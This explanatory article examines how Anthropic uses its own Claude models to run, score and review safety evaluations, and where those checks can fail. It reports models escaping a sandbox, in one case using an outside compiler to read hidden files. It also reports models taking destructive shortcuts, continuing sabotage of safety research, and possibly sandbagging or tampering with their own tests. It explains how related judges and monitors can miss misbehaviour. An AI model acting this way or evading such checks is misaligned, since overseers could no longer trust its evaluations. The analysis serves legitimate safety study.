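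Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 shows how early scores can affect the rest of an evaluation. The company uses benchmark thresholds to rule out dangerous capability levels. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds for autonomous AI research, so Anthropic could not rule out the next capability level from benchmarks alone. It relied mainly on impressions of the model's work on long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. If the scores had been clearly lower, the benchmarks would have been enough to rule out that level.

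None of the experiments above tests this directly. In each, researchers chose the tests in advance, and a model's early scores did not determine whether it took the later tests. A direct test could put password-locked models through a two-stage evaluation and count how many never reach the second stage. Oak would be a hard case because it underperformed on only one kind of task. If a short set of cybersecurity challenges decided whether a longer cybersecurity evaluation followed, Oak's normal scores on everything else would not reveal that it had underperformed on the short set.

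Developers can make a low early score less decisive by training the model on a solved example before the screening test. False alarms then matter less, because a harmless model that improves with training only has to take another test. As a related safeguard, Anthropic already bases its capability assessment on the highest score achieved by any version of the model, including the helpful-only versions. This corrects for a version that underperforms, as long as at least one other version performs at full ability.

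## How much do AI developers use models to evaluate themselves?

Anthropic uses its own models at almost every step of its safety evaluations, according to the system cards it publishes with new releases. Claude models debug the test software, play the users in simulated conversations, score the results, screen training transcripts and review the draft report. People write most of the scenarios, read a small share of the transcripts and decide whether to release the model. Outside organisations also run their own tests, which have caught some failures that the internal tests missed.

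### A model that debugged its own tests

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its own abilities are measured, and warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

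This infrastructure is the software that runs a test. It gives the model its tools, enforces time limits and calculates the score. Changing it can greatly affect the results. In one automated test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance when Anthropic replaced the standard scaffold, the program that lets a model work in steps, with an experimental one.

Mistakes in this software can also go unnoticed until results are published. Gray Swan, a company that tests whether hidden instructions in files and web pages can hijack a model, found one in its own evaluations for earlier system cards. A default setting had changed, so some runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning. In the corrected computer-use tests that Anthropic published in September, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with reasoning and 3.57% without it. A wrong label could therefore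 make a model look about twenty times as robust without reasoning as it is. Nothing suggests that a model caused this error, but a bug that a model introduced while repairing a test could go unnoticed in the same way.

Anthropic argued that the risk with Opus 4.6 was small because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because the model may have helped to run some of the tests behind it.

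Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. They run tests that would miss such a goal 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to 0.6%. But if a model with such a goal could interfere with the tests so that they missed it 90% of the time, the same result would lower the probability only to 1.8%. The evaluators would then be relying almost entirely on their initial estimate, which corresponds to Anthropic's first reason.

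The evaluation of Opus 4.6 did not depend entirely on the model itself. UK AISI and other outside organisations also tested it, and a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed and criticised the report on its capabilities. But both of Anthropic's reasons concern deliberate interference and give no assurance about accidental bugs, which are probably the more common danger when a model repairs tests under time pressure.

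### How the audit of Opus 4.8 worked

For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic ran about 2,600 simulated sessions to look for bad behaviour:

1. The audit starts from a list of about 1,300 scenarios, most of them written by hand. They include requests for harmful help, opportunities to misbehave unprompted, and ordinary use.
2. An *investigator* model acts out each scenario. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent the results of tools and insert replies that the tested model never gave. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. In some sessions, the tested model works with real tools on an isolated computer.
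3. A judge model reads the session and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deception, flattery and reckless use of tools.
4. Anthropic averages the scores and compares them with those of other Claude models.

Claude Mythos Preview and a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 both investigated every scenario and scored the sessions. Since the investigator decides how to pursue each scenario, these models influenced both the selection and the grading of evidence. An automated process also helped choose 23 scenarios based on real sessions inside Anthropic. It screened for sessions that offered a good opportunity to undermine the company's safety work.

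Opus 4.7 also screened Opus 4.8's training transcripts and found Opus 4.8's speculation about graders. It summarised the transcripts in stages, condensing earlier summaries into shorter ones, and then rated each final summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts throughout training. If the first summary leaves out a fault, later ones cannot include it, so the researchers would find it only if they opened that transcript for some other reason.

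Anthropic reports that experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts and spent more than a hundred hours on the alignment assessment. The targeted tests alone produced tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts. If experts spent a hundred hours only on reading, at five minutes per transcript, they could read 1,200.

In the check for sandbagging, a model's scores determined which transcripts a person reviewed. Mythos Preview graded 780 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher then reviewed the five that scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern. In four, the model was weighing conflicting demands of the task, and in the fifth it had written the same trivial line of code hundreds of times. None showed clear signs of deliberate underperformance.

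This procedure did not require anyone to read even a random sample of the other 775 transcripts, so the result depends on Mythos Preview having detected whatever was in them.

### What agreement between related judges can show

Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed. Replacing one with the other would never have reversed a statistically significant difference between two tested models. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on one investigator's quirks, but weaker evidence that they are right, because both investigators come from the same developer and may share assumptions about what counts as bad behaviour.

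Agreement between judges can increase as the protection they provide gets worse. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of the sessions with serious misbehaviour. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of those sessions and both miss 4%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on all of those sessions but both miss 20%. A team that saw only how often the judges agreed would prefer the second pair.

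The concern applies most directly to a test of how well Opus 4.8 follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The test produced about 1,000 conversations per model, and Opus 4.7 alone scored them on 15 dimensions from −3 to +3. Opus 4.8 came first or was statistically tied with the best model on all 15. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might score highly simply because it reasons like its grader, but did not think the grader's biases explained much of the result.

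In support, it cited its self-preference test, in which a judge scores the same transcript under different authors' names. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in that test, but the judge in the constitution test was Opus 4.7, which had shown a small but statistically significant bias of up to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. A bias of that size is unlikely to explain a large lead, though it could matter between models with nearly equal scores. The self-preference test also changes only the name on the transcript, so it cannot detect a judge that approves of a decision because it would have made the same one.

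The results give some evidence against simple favouritism. Opus 4.7 scored Opus 4.8 at least as highly as itself on the constitution test. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic published in September, Claude Mythos 5 was the judge and rated itself worse for overall misbehaviour than either Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5. A judge with a strong preference for its own conduct would probably not have done this.

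Comparing models also removes some kinds of bias. If a judge scores every Claude model half a point too high, the differences between their scores stay the same. The differences become unreliable when the judge favors models whose reasoning is most like its own, which could easily include a newer model trained by similar methods. If the judge misses a flaw that two models share equally, it would still be correct to rate them as equal, but both would look safer than they are.

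### Judges from other developers

The best answer to the problem of related judges is a set of tests using Petri, an open-source tool for the same style of audit. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, ran these tests with UK AISI. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted as investigators, and those two models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every session. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures.

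Averaging the scores of three judges limits the influence of each one. If Opus 4.7 had scored Claude's misbehaviour 0.3 points too low, the average would have fallen by only 0.1. However, the published chart gives only this average, so readers cannot see whether Opus 4.7 gave Claude lower misbehaviour scores than the other two judges did. The judges may also share some errors, as models from different developers often do.

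The outside test was also narrower than the internal audit. It used 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many, and the investigators had to invent all the tool results, which makes a session harder to simulate convincingly. However, its judges were more independent than the internal audit's.

UK AISI also ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 4.8. It had the model work as a research agent in a simulated AI company and watched for attempts to compromise safety research. The model made none on its own initiative. When the testers inserted earlier steps in which the model had already begun such an attempt, it actively continued 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. UK AISI advised caution because the inserted steps were artificial, the scenarios covered few situations and the model could often recognise a test.

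### A model that reviews the report

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had access to many internal chat channels and could send other agents to check details. It judged the draft broadly accurate and found no false statements. But it pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training, which weakened the claim that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders had not affected its behaviour. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

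Such a reviewer can catch differences between what staff say to each other and what they publish, but it cannot establish that the staff are right. Its opinion may also be influenced by earlier reviews. Anthropic found that, unless told otherwise, the reviewer looked up the review of the previous system card and wrote a very similar one.

Mythos 5 reviewed the corresponding draft for Mythos 5.1. It called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", but objected that the published list of the audit's blind spots did not mention thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours, and that the draft mentioned two observations by outside partners only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise such rare behaviours well. It also said that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, and that it considered both less worrying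 than an incident it had reported in full.

### What had changed by September 2026

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Their audit had about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios, which made it larger than the one for Opus 4.8, but the models that ran it were more alike. The table compares the main steps in the two assessments.

| Step | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
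|---|---|---|
| Writing audit scenarios | Mostly people | Mostly people |
| Running the audit | Mythos Preview and a helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 and a helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Scoring the audit | The same two models | Mythos 5 |
| Screening training transcripts | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8, for cheating and talk of graders |
| Reviewing the draft | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
| Transcripts read by experts | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds |
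| Outside testers | UK AISI, Meridian Labs and Andon Labs | METR, Gray Swan and an unnamed partner, among others |

Both columns describe Anthropic, so they show how one company's practice changed, not what is normal in the industry. OpenAI also has outsiders test its models. Apollo Research, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra.

With Mythos 5 as the only judge, the September audit could no longer check one model's scores against another's. The larger number of sessions does not make up for this, because more sessions reduce random variation but do not correct a judge's consistent mistakes.

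Bias could also matter more in later audits, because each generation of Claude has tended to help judge the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade transcripts clearly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, though the difference was only 0.1 points out of 10.

### Failures that the internal tests missed

Anthropic wrote in September that outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught several recent failures, including incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. After those incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

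In a milder case, an outside partner had Fable 5.1 work inside a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain it, but let it send code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its earlier records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, partly because the models had not hidden their actions or changed anything outside the test.

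This is tampering rather than misleading signals, because the model obtained information that evaluators meant to hide from it. It did not misstate its confidence, grade itself generously or leave anything out of a report. Checking a random sample of its answers would not have exposed the tampering, since an answer taken from a hidden file can be correct. Evaluators instead have to secure the test environment and examine what the model did in it.

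The internal audit has known gaps where such failures might occur. Anthropic lists very long sessions, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible unless the model breaks out of its sandbox. Models given such tasks sometimes look for holes in the sandbox. Some gaps come from the investigator. For example, it has to play every other agent in a group, and may not reproduce how real agents influence one another.

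An older model can also be too weak to check a newer one. During the training of Mythos 5.1, manual review found that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords or taking other destructive shortcuts. Anthropic had tested these tasks before training, but with less capable models that could not find some of the shortcuts. It also had not rechecked old tasks after improving its procedure. A full audit then found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded such behaviour or left room for it. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these shortcuts when given much more computing time and more specific instructions.

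Outside testing has become more regular, but much of it measures what models can do. METR's tests supported Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was still well below the company's human researchers. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also cites external testing to support its finding on AI research ability. For the finding that the risk from misalignment is low, the card's summary refers to Anthropic's own Risk Report of August 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists another METR report on capabilities in the next model's card. A capability test can show that a model is too weak to do certain kinds of damage, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if it were stronger.

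### When the tested model judges the test

An audit predicts real behaviour only if the model treats the audit like real use. To measure this, Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 itself how likely each transcript in a set was to be a synthetic test, then compared its answers for audit sessions with those for 89 real internal sessions.

Opus 4.8 easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones. It had more trouble with sessions that continued real work in a coding sandbox, which Anthropic took as an encouraging sign that behaviour in the sandbox is representative. But those sessions consisted almost entirely of text from the real session, with only a few invented turns at the end, so the real text may have dominated the model's rating of how realistic they were. The rating also comes from the model being evaluated, and Anthropic pointed out that "a malicious model could easily sandbag this measurement"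 by calling an obvious test realistic.

Anthropic therefore also looks for suspicion that a model does not express. It did this with Opus 4.6 and with its newest models, announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to the newest models' system card, an investigator with tools for interpreting the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge rates several internal states from 1 to 10. For evaluation awareness, a score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice.

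Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, as in the earlier example of 1,000 runs, an audit makes it look safer than it is. A model might also behave worse when it suspects a test, perhaps because it takes fewer precautions when it thinks that nothing is real, and an audit would then make it look less safe than it is. Suppose Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in 5% of the transcripts in which it acts on a suspicion of being tested and in 1% of the others. The audit would report an overall rate of 2.7%, but the expected rate in real use would be 1% if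 real use resembles the other transcripts. Publishing separate rates for the two groups of transcripts would help readers tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or less safe.
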